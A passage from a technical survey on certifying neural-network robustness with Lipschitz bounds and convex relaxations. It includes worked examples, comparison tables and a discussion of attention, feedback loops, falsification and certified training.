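| One hidden layer, 500 neurons | 5 s | 3 s |
| One hidden layer, 3,000 neurons | 735 s | 473 s |
| 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons, in parts | 136 s | 40 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, in parts | 708 s | 216 s |

With one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron takes about 140 times as long when the number of neurons increases sixfold. The last network, with 50,000 neurons, takes no longer than a single layer of 3,000, but only because the team split it into five-layer parts and multiplied their bounds. With about 100 parts, this brings back much of the looseness of the norm product. If each part's bound is 5 per cent too high, the product is about 130 times too high.

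The team also found that networks trained to resist perturbations had lower Lipschitz bounds than networks trained normally. As the team increased the perturbation size used in training, both the bounds and the test accuracy fell.

### Faster bounds

Xue and colleagues speed up LipSDP with the chordal decomposition described earlier, and they prove that the resulting method, Chordal-LipSDP, gives the same bound. Their largest network has two inputs and 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons. If there is no coupling, the decomposition replaces one matrix with 2,452 rows with 49 matrices of at most 100 rows each.

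They compared running times on 50 random networks with up to 50 neurons per layer. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster for networks deeper than about 20 layers, but not always faster for networks with ten or fewer, where setting up many small constraints can take more time than they save. The norm product took less than 0.1 seconds on every network.

A third group of methods avoids semidefinite solvers. Any multipliers that satisfy LipSDP's inequality give a valid bound, so a formula for reasonable multipliers can replace the search for the best ones. Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that even the norm product corresponds to one such choice, which sets each layer's multiplier from the norms of the weight matrices alone. ECLipsE-Fast (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) also accounts for how earlier layers shape the changes that reach each layer.

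ECLipsE-Fast works through the layers in order. Number the weight matrices W₁, W₂ and so on, and start with M₁ = I. At each hidden layer k:

1. Compute G = WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ and its largest eigenvalue g.
2. Set the layer's multiplier to λ = 1/g.
3. Pass Mₖ₊₁ = 2λI − λ²G to the next layer.

The Lipschitz bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of G for the output layer. The matrix M contains information about directions, which the norm product discards. For p, the first layer gives g = 2 and the final bound is √2, between the norm product of 2 and the true value of 1.

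Syed and Hu show that λ = 1/g is not always the best choice. Any λ = c/g with c between 0 and 2 gives a valid bound. For p the bound is √(2/c), which approaches 1 as c approaches 2. For q the best value is c = 1, and the bound stays at 2:

| Method | p(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) | q(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 1 |
| Norm product | 2 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 2 |
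| ECLipsE-Fast with the best c | Approaches 1 | 2 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | 2 |

The best c depends on the network, so Syed and Hu search over values of c. They also try several other formulas and keep the lowest result. One formula, ECLipsE-GC, replaces the largest eigenvalue with sums of absolute values along the rows of G, which are faster to compute and give each neuron its own multiplier. Another, ECLipsE-Shift, separates the diagonal of G from the rest before bounding it.

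| Network | ECLipsE-Fast | Best new bound | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers, 100 neurons per layer | 18.79 | 17.32 | ECLipsE-Shift |
| MNIST, three layers, 400 neurons per layer | 19.92 | 18.92 | ECLipsE-Shift |
| Random, 20 layers of 100 neurons | 0.31 | 0.30 | ECLipsE-GC |
| Random, 100 layers of 100 neurons | 74.57 | 67.64 | ECLipsE-GC |

These reductions of 3 to 9 per cent lengthen a certified radius by at most about a tenth. No formula gives the tightest bound on every network. On the MNIST network with 400 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-GC gives a bound of 21.38, which is looser than the one from ECLipsE-Fast. The comparison also leaves out LipSDP, so it doesn't show how much tightness is lost in exchange for the formulas' speed.

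### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) extend LipSDP to recurrent networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*. They write out N steps as an ordinary network with N layers that share the same weights. Their method, RNN-SDP, uses a diagonal T, so the error in LipSDP-Network does not affect it.

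This larger network takes the whole sequence and the initial hidden state as input, so the bound covers both noisy measurements and a wrong starting state. The starting state matters in predictive control, for example, where the controller restarts its model at every planning step. RNN-SDP bounds the output at the last step, so guaranteeing every step up to N requires solving N programs, one for each length.

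Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 small networks on a regression task, predicting the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows. During training they kept the norm of the recurrent weight matrix below 1, since otherwise a small error could grow without limit over a long sequence. They used a gradient search for the most sensitive pair of inputs to get a lower bound on each network's true Lipschitz constant.

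For one-step sequences, the average certified bound was less than 1 per cent above this lower limit. For long sequences, up to 100 steps, the gap settled at about 30 per cent. With that gap, the certified radius τ/L is at least 77 per cent of the true radius, which is tight enough to be useful. The constants were highest for short sequences, because an error in the initial state had little time to fade.

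The team also estimated the Lipschitz constant from 10 million random pairs of inputs. This gave a much lower estimate than the gradient search, particularly for long sequences, and treating it as the true constant would overstate the network's robustness. Restricting the inputs to their known range lowered the certified bound by only 1.1 per cent on average. Tanh is steepest at zero, which is inside that range, so the restriction excludes few of the most sensitive inputs.

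### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

A tight bound doesn't help much if the network's Lipschitz constant is large. The alternative is to limit the constant during training. Pauli and colleagues do this with LipSDP's inequality, using two copies of the weights. One copy fits the data by gradient descent, the other satisfies the inequality for a chosen bound L, and a penalty pulls the two together. The second copy satisfies the bound throughout training, but every round requires solving a semidefinite program.

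If every layer of a network is 1-Lipschitz, the product of the layers' constants is at most 1, so no solver is needed to bound the network's constant. In regression, the value 1 is only a convention, because the output can be rescaled. For example, if the output must change by at most τ = 0.5 under any perturbation of size up to 0.1, a 1-Lipschitz network with its output multiplied by 5 meets this requirement at every input, with no verification after training.

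Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant L reduces accuracy if the correct outputs change faster than the limit allows. If two inputs are a distance of 1 apart and their correct outputs differ by 8, a network with L = 5 must be wrong by at least 1.5 on one of them.

**Rescaled layers.** Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value gives it a norm of exactly 1, but the layer then shrinks changes in every direction with a smaller singular value. If the singular values are 10 and 1, rescaling turns them into 1 and 0.1, and a change in the weaker direction loses 90 per cent of its size. Over several layers, the network's output can become almost constant, which makes the network very robust but a poor fit to the data.

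**Orthogonal layers.** An orthogonal matrix has only singular values of 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to train such matrices with ordinary gradient methods. The Cayley transform starts from a matrix B with Bᵀ = −B and computes

(I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹,

which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, B has a single free entry b, and the result is a rotation by 2·arctan(b/2). Setting b to 2 gives a quarter turn, but no value of b gives a half turn, because the transform cannot produce a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1.

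Björck's method starts from any full-rank matrix W and repeatedly replaces it with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each step changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. If no singular value starts above √3, none exceeds 1 after the first step, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz even if the iteration stops early.

**Activations.** ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it loses information that the next layer may need. If we rescale both layers of p to norm 1, the network computes |x|/2, which has slope 1/2 where the norms permit 1. An activation that sorts a pair of values avoids this loss. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), the activation puts the larger value first, and the second layer combines the two with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 to give |x|. Both matrices have norm 1 and sorting is 1-Lipschitz, so the product of the norms equals the network's Lipschitz constant.

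**Margin-based training.** An ordinary classifier can double its margins by doubling its output weights, but this also doubles L and leaves the radius unchanged. With L fixed at 1, a larger margin always means a larger radius. The training loss can therefore penalise any example whose correct label has a margin below a target. Certifying an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, for instance, requires a margin of at least √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2.

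Ideally, the score difference of a two-class network would equal the distance to the decision boundary, and every certificate would be exact. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed for this, which they call signed distance classifiers. If the score difference grows more slowly than the distance, the certified radius is still valid but smaller than the true distance.

The standard measure of such a classifier is its certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Massena and colleagues' street-scene network, scored on pixels instead of whole images, reached about 82 per cent at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. This result is better evidence of speed and scale than of strong robustness.

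### Why standard attention has no global constant

These methods assume that every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, which is not true of dot-product attention, the central operation of a transformer. An attention layer receives a list of vectors, called tokens, and computes a query, a key and a value for each. For each token, a softmax turns the dot products of its query with every key into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

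Two one-dimensional tokens are enough to show the problem. Let the tokens be a and b, and let every query, key and value equal its token. The output for the first token is

(e^(a·a)·a + e^(a·b)·b)/(e^(a·a) + e^(a·b)).

At a = 0, both weights are ½ and the output is b/2. The output's slope with respect to a there is ½ + b²/4, which is 1.5 when b = 2, 25.5 when b = 10 and about 2,500 when b = 100. Since b can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant L holds for all inputs.

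Standard attention is not globally Lipschitz, a general result that Luo and colleagues credit to Kim and colleagues (2021). The cause is that attention multiplies inputs by one another. A small change in a changes the dot product a·b by b times as much, and the resulting shift in the weights then acts on a value of size b. The softmax is not the cause, because its own Lipschitz constant is only ½.

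A finite constant exists if the inputs stay within a known region. The survey includes a bound by Castin and colleagues that covers all inputs whose Euclidean length is at most r. For large r, the bound grows in proportion to r² and to the square root of the number of tokens. A certificate for a transformer with standard attention must therefore specify which inputs it covers, and a bound that multiplies the constants of the layers also needs a limit on the size of the vectors entering each attention layer.

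## Choosing between a relaxation and a Lipschitz bound

A relaxation bounds the outputs for one set of inputs, and it can use the network's biases, the signs of its weights and the link between each input and its output. A global Lipschitz constant applies to every input, but it describes only the network's steepest slope and bounds only how far the output can move from a known value.

### Both methods on the example network

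The table lists the bounds for f(x) = relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2) with both inputs between −1 and 1. The two Lipschitz ranges start from f(0) = 0. Every point of the box is within 1 of the centre in the ℓ∞ norm, while the corners are √2 away in the ℓ2 norm.

| Method | Range of f | Proves f ≤ 2.5 | Proves f ≥ 2·x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | [0, 4] | No | No |
| Linear program with triangles | [0, 3] | No | Yes |
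| DeepSDP | [0, 2.414] | Yes | Yes |
| Exact ℓ∞ constant, 2 | [−2, 2] | Yes | No |
| Exact ℓ2 constant, 2 | [−2.83, 2.83] | No | No |
| Exact range | [0, 2] | Yes | No |

The ℓ∞ constant gives a better upper bound than either convex relaxation, but only because it is exact. Multiplying the two layers' ℓ∞ norms gives 4 instead of 2, and the resulting range of [−4, 4] is worse than the one from interval propagation.

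Neither family always gives the tighter bound, even on networks with two neurons. The ranking reverses for the network q(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x. On the interval from −1 to 1, interval propagation returns the exact range, [−1, 1], while LipSDP returns a Lipschitz constant of 2, which gives a range of [−2, 2].

Since both kinds of bound are sound, a verifier can compute both and keep the overlap. For the example network, intervals give [0, 4] and the ℓ∞ constant gives [−2, 2], so the overlap is [0, 2], the exact range. The lower bound of 0 comes from interval propagation, which captures the fact that a sum of ReLUs is never negative, while a Lipschitz constant does not.

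A Lipschitz certificate also needs a margin. It takes the value of the specification function F at a known input and adds the largest increase the Lipschitz constant allows, so it can only succeed if F is below zero at that input. For the specification f ≥ 2·x1, F = 2·x1 − f(x), which is zero at the centre of the box and wherever both neurons are on. No positive Lipschitz constant gives a certificate from those inputs.

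### Changing norms

A Lipschitz bound in the wrong norm can be less precise than a loose relaxation. For a network with n inputs, an ℓ2 constant must be multiplied by √n to give an ℓ∞ constant, because a box's corners are √n times as far from its centre as its faces are. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55. If the network has an ℓ2 constant of 1 and the output tolerance is 0.5, the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5, but the largest box inside that ball has a half-width of only 0.009. For pixel values from 0 to 1, that is 2.3 grey levels out of 255.

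The factor is a worst case, and the actual loss depends on how the network's sensitivity is spread over its inputs. A function that adds all 3,072 values has an ℓ2 constant of √3,072 and an ℓ∞ constant of 3,072, so the conversion is exact. A function that returns one of the values has a constant of 1 in both norms, so the converted ℓ∞ constant is 55 times too large.

An ℓ∞ constant for a network with one output is also a valid ℓ2 constant, because a perturbation's ℓ∞ norm never exceeds its ℓ2 norm. It may be too large by a factor of up to √n, which happens when the network computes the sum of its n inputs. Similarly, a relaxation's certificate for a box of half-width ε also covers the ℓ2 ball of radius ε, although the corners of the box are ε√n from its center.

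Fazlyab and colleagues give a general formula for converting LipSDP's ℓ2 constant to other norms. For n-dimensional vectors, it multiplies the constant by n^(1/p − 1/q), where the output norm is ℓp and the input norm is ℓq. The inequality behind it holds only when p is at most 2 and q is at least 2. When both norms are ℓ∞, the formula wrongly gives a factor of 1. For example, x1 + x2 has an ℓ2 constant of √2, but raising both inputs by 1, a change of size 1 in ℓ∞, raises the output by 2.

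### Tightness, cost and reuse

| | Relaxation | Lipschitz bound on an ordinary network | Network built to be 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness | From very loose to exact, depending on computation | Usually too loose to use | Useful at small radii |
| Work for each new input | Under a second to hours | One run of the network | One run of the network |
| Reuse | None outside the input set | Every input | Every input |
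| Norm | Tightest for ℓ∞ | Usually ℓ2 | Set by the design |
| Architecture | Any operation with linear bounds over a range | Layers with a finite constant | Specially designed layers |
| Special training | Helps greatly | Needed in practice | Always needed |

Some applications produce inputs too quickly for a relaxation, which takes more work per input than a Lipschitz bound. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and a verifier that needs one second for each would take 30 hours to certify them. Brau and colleagues conclude that even relaxed verifiers are not yet fast enough for systems with soft real-time limits. A relaxation also checks only one perturbation size at a time, so finding the largest certifiable radius takes a search, whereas a Lipschitz constant gives a radius directly.

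Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so a Lipschitz certificate for a network that uses it covers only a fixed region, as a relaxation does, and loses the advantage of reuse.

Li and colleagues rank deterministic methods for ordinary classifiers by tightness. The general Lipschitz bound is the loosest, followed by interval propagation, linear relaxations and semidefinite relaxations. Relaxations of several neurons together are the tightest of the incomplete methods. In their benchmark of larger networks, the methods other than linear relaxation were too slow or certified almost no images. They recommend complete verification or linear relaxations over semidefinite programming because semidefinite programming takes too long to run.

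The ranking changes when designers train the network to suit the certificate. The next table shows the best deterministic results Li and colleagues had collected by August 2022, as the percentage of test images both classified correctly and certified.

| Dataset and perturbation | Best Lipschitz-based | Best relaxation-based |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 93.20 | 93.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 54.12 | 60.5 |
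| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.06 | 34.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 59.16 | 51.96 |

The Lipschitz-based results in the ℓ∞ norm come from a neuron that is designed for that norm and computes ‖x − w‖∞ + b instead of a weighted sum. If no coordinate of x moves by more than ε, the ℓ∞ distance from x to w can't change by more than ε, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ and needs no conversion factor from another norm.

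These figures are old and concern only classifiers. Each result also comes from a different network, so the figures don't show which method would certify more of a given network. Li and colleagues found that a network trained for one kind of certificate often does badly under another. Training for randomised smoothing, for example, makes predictions reliable under noise but can leave many unstable neurons, which a linear relaxation handles poorly. It is therefore best to choose the verifier before training the network.

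### Relaxing the derivative

A local Lipschitz constant can be far smaller than the global one. For the example network, the local constant is 0 around (−0.5, 0), while the global constant is 2. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds local constants by applying linear relaxations to the network's derivatives.

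The derivative of a ReLU network is the product of its weight matrices, with the neurons' slopes applied between them. A neuron's slope is 1 if it is always on, 0 if it is always off, and either if it is unstable. At z = 0, the method allows any slope between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant for a single output is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of its partial derivatives with respect to the inputs.

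For the example network over the whole box, let the neurons' slopes be s1 and s2, each between 0 and 1. The derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are

s1 + s2 and s1 − s2.

The first of the two derivatives lies between 0 and 2, so it equals its absolute value. The second lies between −1 and 1, and over that range the chord between the end points bounds |t| above by the constant 1. The sum of the absolute values is therefore at most s1 + s2 + 1, which is at most 3, while the true Lipschitz constant is 2.

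Branching once, on whether the first neuron is on or off, removes the error and gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 2. If the neuron is off, the derivatives are s2 and −s2. Their signs are known, so their absolute values add up to 2·s2, which is at most 2. If it is on, the derivatives are 1 + s2 and 1 − s2, which add up to 2.

Deeper networks need one more relaxation. On the way back through the layers, the method multiplies the slope s of an unstable neuron by a derivative J that may itself have either sign. Suppose J lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The product sJ is at most max(J, 0), which is a ReLU applied to J, and the top edge of the familiar triangle gives

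sJ ≤ 0.5·J + 0.75.

At J = −1 this bound is 0.25. An older method, RecurJac, uses a bound of 1.5 for every J in the range. Shi and colleagues prove that theirs is the tightest linear bound on this product.

The table compares methods on the same networks and regions. It shows upper bounds on the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, averaged over 100 test images, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Relaxed derivative | With branching |
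|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 (5 s) | 397 (52 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 (8 s) | 5,459 (60 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 (11 s) | – |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million (30 s) | – |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 (137 s) | – |

For the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, the relaxed bound is 92 times lower than the product but still too high for most certificates. At 18,638, it allows a change of 0.001 in every input value to move a class score by more than 18. Branching lowers the bound a lot on the fully connected network but hardly at all on the convolutional one, where a minute of branching splits only a few of the unstable neurons that matter.

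LipSDP could not handle any of these networks. On a smaller one with 16 inputs and 32 neurons per hidden layer, a mixed-integer solver found the exact ℓ∞ constant to be 12.13. The relaxed derivative gave 12.28 without branching, and LipSDP gave 21.49. Shi and colleagues obtained the LipSDP figure by multiplying an ℓ2 bound of about 5.4 by √16 and include it for reference only, so it is not a fair measure of LipSDP. The exact ℓ∞ constant implies that the true ℓ2 constant is at least 12.13/4, or about 3.0, so LipSDP's own ℓ2 bound is at most 1.8 times the true constant and may be much closer to it.

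With 64 neurons per layer, LipSDP took 103 seconds and the relaxed derivative took 6. With 128 neurons per layer, LipSDP produced no bound within 1,000 seconds. The mixed-integer solver, stopped at the same time limit, gave a bound of 457, which is looser than the product of the norms, 49.

These comparisons between Lipschitz bounds don't show whether a local constant certifies more than a direct relaxation of the output. A local constant, like a direct relaxation, must be calculated separately for each region, so for a tolerance around one input it is simpler to bound the output directly. A local constant is more useful when the requirement concerns every pair of inputs in a region, because a direct relaxation can express that requirement only with two copies of the network.

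The bounds on the derivatives also keep information about their signs, which a Lipschitz constant discards. In the example network, s1 + s2 is never negative, which proves that f never falls as x1 rises. The same bounds prove that f ≥ 2·x1, which the Lipschitz constant could not prove. The derivative of f(x) − 2·x1 with respect to x1 is s1 + s2 − 2, which is never positive, so the difference is smallest at x1 = 1. On that edge neither pre-activation is negative, so f is 2 and the difference is 0.

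Shi and colleagues used these signs to check monotonicity in a network that predicts whether a person's income is high. They let one feature vary over its full range in the data and held the others fixed at a real person's values. They proved that the prediction rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people, with years of education for 58 and with age for 40. RecurJac proved the same for 95, 55 and 32 people, respectively.

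### Lipschitz bounds inside branch and bound

Branch and bound usually calls a relaxation on every case. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, use a Lipschitz constant instead. They compute one constant L with LipSDP for each direction in which they want to bound the output, then split the input box and reuse L for every part. To bound a linear function J of the output from below on one part, they run the network at its centre and subtract the largest possible change:

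J ≥ J(centre) − L·D/2,

where D is the length of the part's diagonal. An upper bound on a maximum works the same way with a plus sign. For the example network, with an ℓ2 constant of 2, the whole box gives 0 + 2·√2, or 2.83. Cutting it into quarters halves the diagonal. The highest value of f at the centre of a quarter is 1, at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the bound there is

1 + 2·(√2/2) ≈ 2.414.

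Four runs of the network and one Lipschitz constant are therefore enough to match DeepSDP and prove f ≤ 2.5. The triangle relaxation gives 2.5 on the right-hand quarters, so the Lipschitz bound is slightly tighter here. Halving every side again lowers the Lipschitz bound to 2.207, and each further round halves the remaining excess.

The number of parts limits the method. To get the bounds on J within ε of each other, the algorithm may have to split until every remaining part has a diagonal of at most 2ε/L. Doubling L halves that length, which in the worst case multiplies the number of parts by 2ⁿ for n inputs. The algorithm usually needs far fewer parts because it discards any that cannot contain the optimum, but Entesari and colleagues still intend it for low-dimensional inputs. Splitting also does not remove the need for a margin. On f ≥ 2·x1, the search would never end, because every part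 where both neurons are on has a bound slightly below zero.

For a feedback loop, LipSDP can be extended to bound the Lipschitz constant of the machine and the controller together. This helps in the one-dimensional system of the earlier section, g(x) = 1.2x + 0.5u, where u is −x clipped to [−1, 1]. Adding the separate constants gives 1.7, but the joint constant is 1.2 because the command always counteracts the state, so the slope of g is 1.2 − 0.5s with s between 0 and 1.

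Their implementation also restricts the slopes to those possible in the current input set. For starting states between 0.5 and 1, the command stays within its limits, so s is 1 and the local constant is 0.7. The centre of the interval moves from 0.75 to 0.525. The table shows the resulting bounds on the next state.

| Method | Next state |
|---|---|
| Separate intervals for state and command | [0.1, 0.95] |
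| Joint constant, 1.2 | [0.225, 0.825] |
| Local joint constant, 0.7 | [0.35, 0.7] |
| Exact | [0.35, 0.7] |

Entesari and colleagues simulate some trajectories and align each box with the directions in which the simulated states vary most, to keep the boxes from widening when the true reachable set is tilted. The samples affect only the shape of the enclosure. The Lipschitz argument still bounds each side, so the result is sound even if the samples are unrepresentative.

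They compared running times on the double integrator, with a small network controller and five time steps. Reach-SDP took 2.01 seconds and the linear relaxation of *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, with its own splitting, took 0.89 seconds. ReachLipBnB's time depended on the accuracy required of each bound:

| Accuracy | Time | Branches | Time, network with lower constant | Branches |
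|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 s | 1,100 | 0.95 s | 200 |
| 0.01 | 1.20 s | 4,300 | 1.06 s | 1,500 |
| 0.001 | 1.52 s | 8,800 | 1.23 s | 2,900 |

In this comparison on one problem, the Lipschitz method and the two relaxations nearly tie. But the three methods do not return equally tight sets, and the paper compares the sets in a plot without giving their sizes. At an accuracy of 0.1, training the controller for a lower Lipschitz constant cut the number of branches by more than 80 per cent but the time by only 4 per cent. Most of the time at that setting is probably spent solving the semidefinite programs, one for each of the 20 bounds.

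### Networks that suit both methods

A network with fewer unstable neurons is easier to relax and often has a lower local Lipschitz constant. To reduce their number, *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) replaces some of a trained network's unstable ReLUs with linear functions γz + ω, whose slope γ and offset ω are learned. A linear function needs no triangle relaxation, so the replaced neurons no longer add relaxation error.

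Earlier work on this technique, called linearity grafting, replaced neurons that were unstable but unimportant. Han and Kim replace influential ones instead. They score each neuron by the width of its pre-activation bounds times its largest weight into selected neurons of the next layer. Working backwards from the last layer, they select the highest-scoring 15 per cent in each layer from among the most unstable neurons. They start from a network trained on attacked images and fine-tune it after the replacement. On MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10, they report better certified robustness and local Lipschitz constants about as low as those of networks trained for certification.

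The paper's theory is weaker than its experiments. One lemma states that replacing an unstable ReLU with a linear function of slope at most 1 never raises the local Lipschitz constant. The network q(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) is a counterexample. It has slope 1 everywhere, but replacing relu(−x) with −x gives relu(x) + x, which has slope 2 for positive x. In a network with one hidden layer, the replacement cannot raise an upper bound that lets each unstable slope vary freely between 0 and 1, because that bound already allows for the new slope. Any fall in the true constant has to come from the choice of neurons and the fine-tuning.

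Grafting also changes the function the network computes, so it can be used to design a network but not to verify one already in service.

### Choosing by task

When a regression network needs a certificate for every prediction at run time, only a Lipschitz constant L computed in advance is fast enough. The largest L the application allows is the tolerance divided by the size of the disturbance. This limit can be checked against gradients at some typical inputs, because each gradient's length is a lower limit on the true constant. If any gradient is longer than the allowed value, no bound, however tight, can give a global certificate, and the network needs retraining with a limit on L. Otherwise, the product of the norms is the first bound to try, and LipSDP-Neuron is the second.

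If the network has only a few inputs, a compromise is to divide the operating range into cells, compute a local Lipschitz constant for each in advance, and look it up at run time. If a perturbation could cross into neighbouring cells, the bound must use the largest constant among the cells it could reach.

For a single high-stakes region, such as the approach to one runway, hours of computation may be acceptable and there is no need to reuse the bound elsewhere, so a relaxation with branch and bound is the natural choice. The analysis can begin with bound propagation and optimised slopes, then split the inputs if there are few of them, or the neurons if there are many inputs. Measuring the disturbance in its own norm from the start avoids the conversion factor of √n.

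For a feedback loop, either method should bound the machine and the controller together. The joint local Lipschitz constant is worth computing first, because a value below 1 around a fixed point proves that nearby trajectories converge to it, however long the system runs. In the one-dimensional system, the constant is 0.7 for |x| ≤ 1 and zero is a fixed point, so every trajectory that starts in this interval stays there and converges to zero. If the constant is above 1, which is common in an unstable machine, the next step is to verify a Lyapunov function or an invariant set with a relaxation. For a reach-avoid property over a few steps and a few state variables, the running times above give no strong reason to prefer either method.

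A relaxation is usually better for a nonlinear specification, because it can follow the curve of the output function and the link between input and output. For example, the pendulum's energy includes the square of its angular velocity ω. If ω is between 1 and 3, the slope of ω² is at most 6, so a Lipschitz bound from ω = 2 allows values from −2 to 10. A relaxation that uses the chord and the tangent at ω = 1 gives the exact range, from 1 to 9. The energy law also lacks the margin that a Lipschitz certificate needs, because a pendulum at rest loses no energy. Even a perfect prediction has F = 0 there, so a Lipschitz bound with a constant above zero cannot certify any neighbourhood of that state.

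## When no certificate is found and when a certificate misleads

An "unknown" result from an incomplete verifier can mean either that the network violates the specification or that the specification holds but the bound is too loose to prove it. Numerical error can make a certificate false, and even a valid certificate may cover the wrong inputs or the wrong property.

### Searching for a counterexample

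When the verifier returns "unknown", the response that takes the least compute is falsification, a gradient search for a counterexample. If the search finds one, no tighter relaxation can certify the property. Otherwise, the highest value the search reached is a lower limit on the true maximum of the specification function F, and the verifier's bound is an upper limit. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verification as approaching the same quantity from opposite sides.

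A failed search means little unless it was thorough. In the example network, relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2), both neurons are off over a quarter of the box. The gradient there is zero, so a search for the largest output that starts at (−0.5, 0) never moves and returns 0. If it starts at (0.5, 0), it climbs to the true maximum, 2. Random restarts solve this problem but not harder ones. The verifier contest includes SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples that gradient searches rarely find. Every SoundnessBench specification in the 2025 contest was false, so any "proof" of one probably indicated a bug in the verifier, as Kaulen and colleagues explain.

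Suppose a regression network estimates the distance to an obstacle as 40 metres, and the tolerance is 1 metre in each direction. An attack and a relaxation give these results:

| Direction of error | Largest error found by attack | Certified limit | Tolerance of 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate | 0.7 m | 1.6 m | Undecided |
| Underestimate | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | Proved |

The largest overestimate lies between 0.7 and 1.6 metres. A tolerance of 0.5 metres is therefore ruled out for overestimates, a tolerance of 1.6 metres is proved, and anything from 0.7 up to 1.6 is undecided. Reporting these two numbers is more useful than reporting "unknown", since an engineer who can accept 1.6 metres needs no further computation. Any further work should go into the upper bound, which has to fall by 0.6 metres but does not have to reach the 0.7 metre error found by the attack.

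The gap between the attack and the bound doesn't show whether the attack is too weak or the bound too loose. On the small digit classifiers that Salman and colleagues checked with a mixed-integer solver, most of the gap came from the relaxation. Li and colleagues note that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for networks trained on attacked images, while most incomplete ones cannot. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are independent, since a network can be hard to fool even when its robustness can't be proved, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify even when its margins are tiny.

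### Remedies in order of cost

The first remedy is to compute better pre-activation bounds, because they tighten every later step without changing the relaxation. Dathathri and colleagues attributed a large gain in certified accuracy to better bounds. The next remedy is a tighter relaxation, with optimised slopes or constraints that link several neurons. In the example network, the pre-activation bounds are already exact, but DeepSDP still lowers the upper bound from 3 to 2.414. Splitting the inputs or neurons comes after that, because the number of cases can grow exponentially.

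Shrinking the input set needs almost no computation, but the resulting certificate covers fewer inputs. On a box of half-width ε, the triangle relaxation bounds the example network's output by 3ε. It can therefore prove f(x) ≤ 2.5 only up to ε = 0.83, although the property holds up to ε = 1.25.

Retraining is the last resort, because it changes the network and so requires engineers to repeat every earlier test.

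### Training a network to be certifiable

Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the training loss. Interval propagation gives each output a central value μ and a radius r. If the correct value is y*, the worst error inside the interval is

|μ − y*| + r.

For μ = 3.1, y* = 3.0 and r = 0.4, this is 0.5. Ordinary training reduces only the error of 0.1 at the unperturbed input, but certified training also reduces the radius r. For a classifier, the loss uses the lowest possible margin between the correct score and each of the others.

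Interval bounds do not account for cancellation between signals. Suppose a layer combines two nearly equal signals, each with radius r, using weights 5 and −5. Changes in the two signals may cancel almost completely, but the computed radius is 10r. Training with these bounds therefore steers the network away from functions that depend on such cancellation. This makes the network easier to verify but limits what it can learn.

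Interval bounds are loose, but they are fast enough to compute at every training step, and the network adapts to them. A stronger verifier can then check the trained network. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods have interval propagation at their core. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses multi-objective optimisation of the training settings, which suits cases where accuracy and certifiability conflict.

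Ladner and colleagues report the accuracy of the six certifiably trained classifiers on which Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN. All values are percentages of 10,000 test images. The last column adds the time-outs to the certified share, which gives an upper limit on the share that is both correct and robust.

| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Network | Correct | Certified | Timed out | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
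| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

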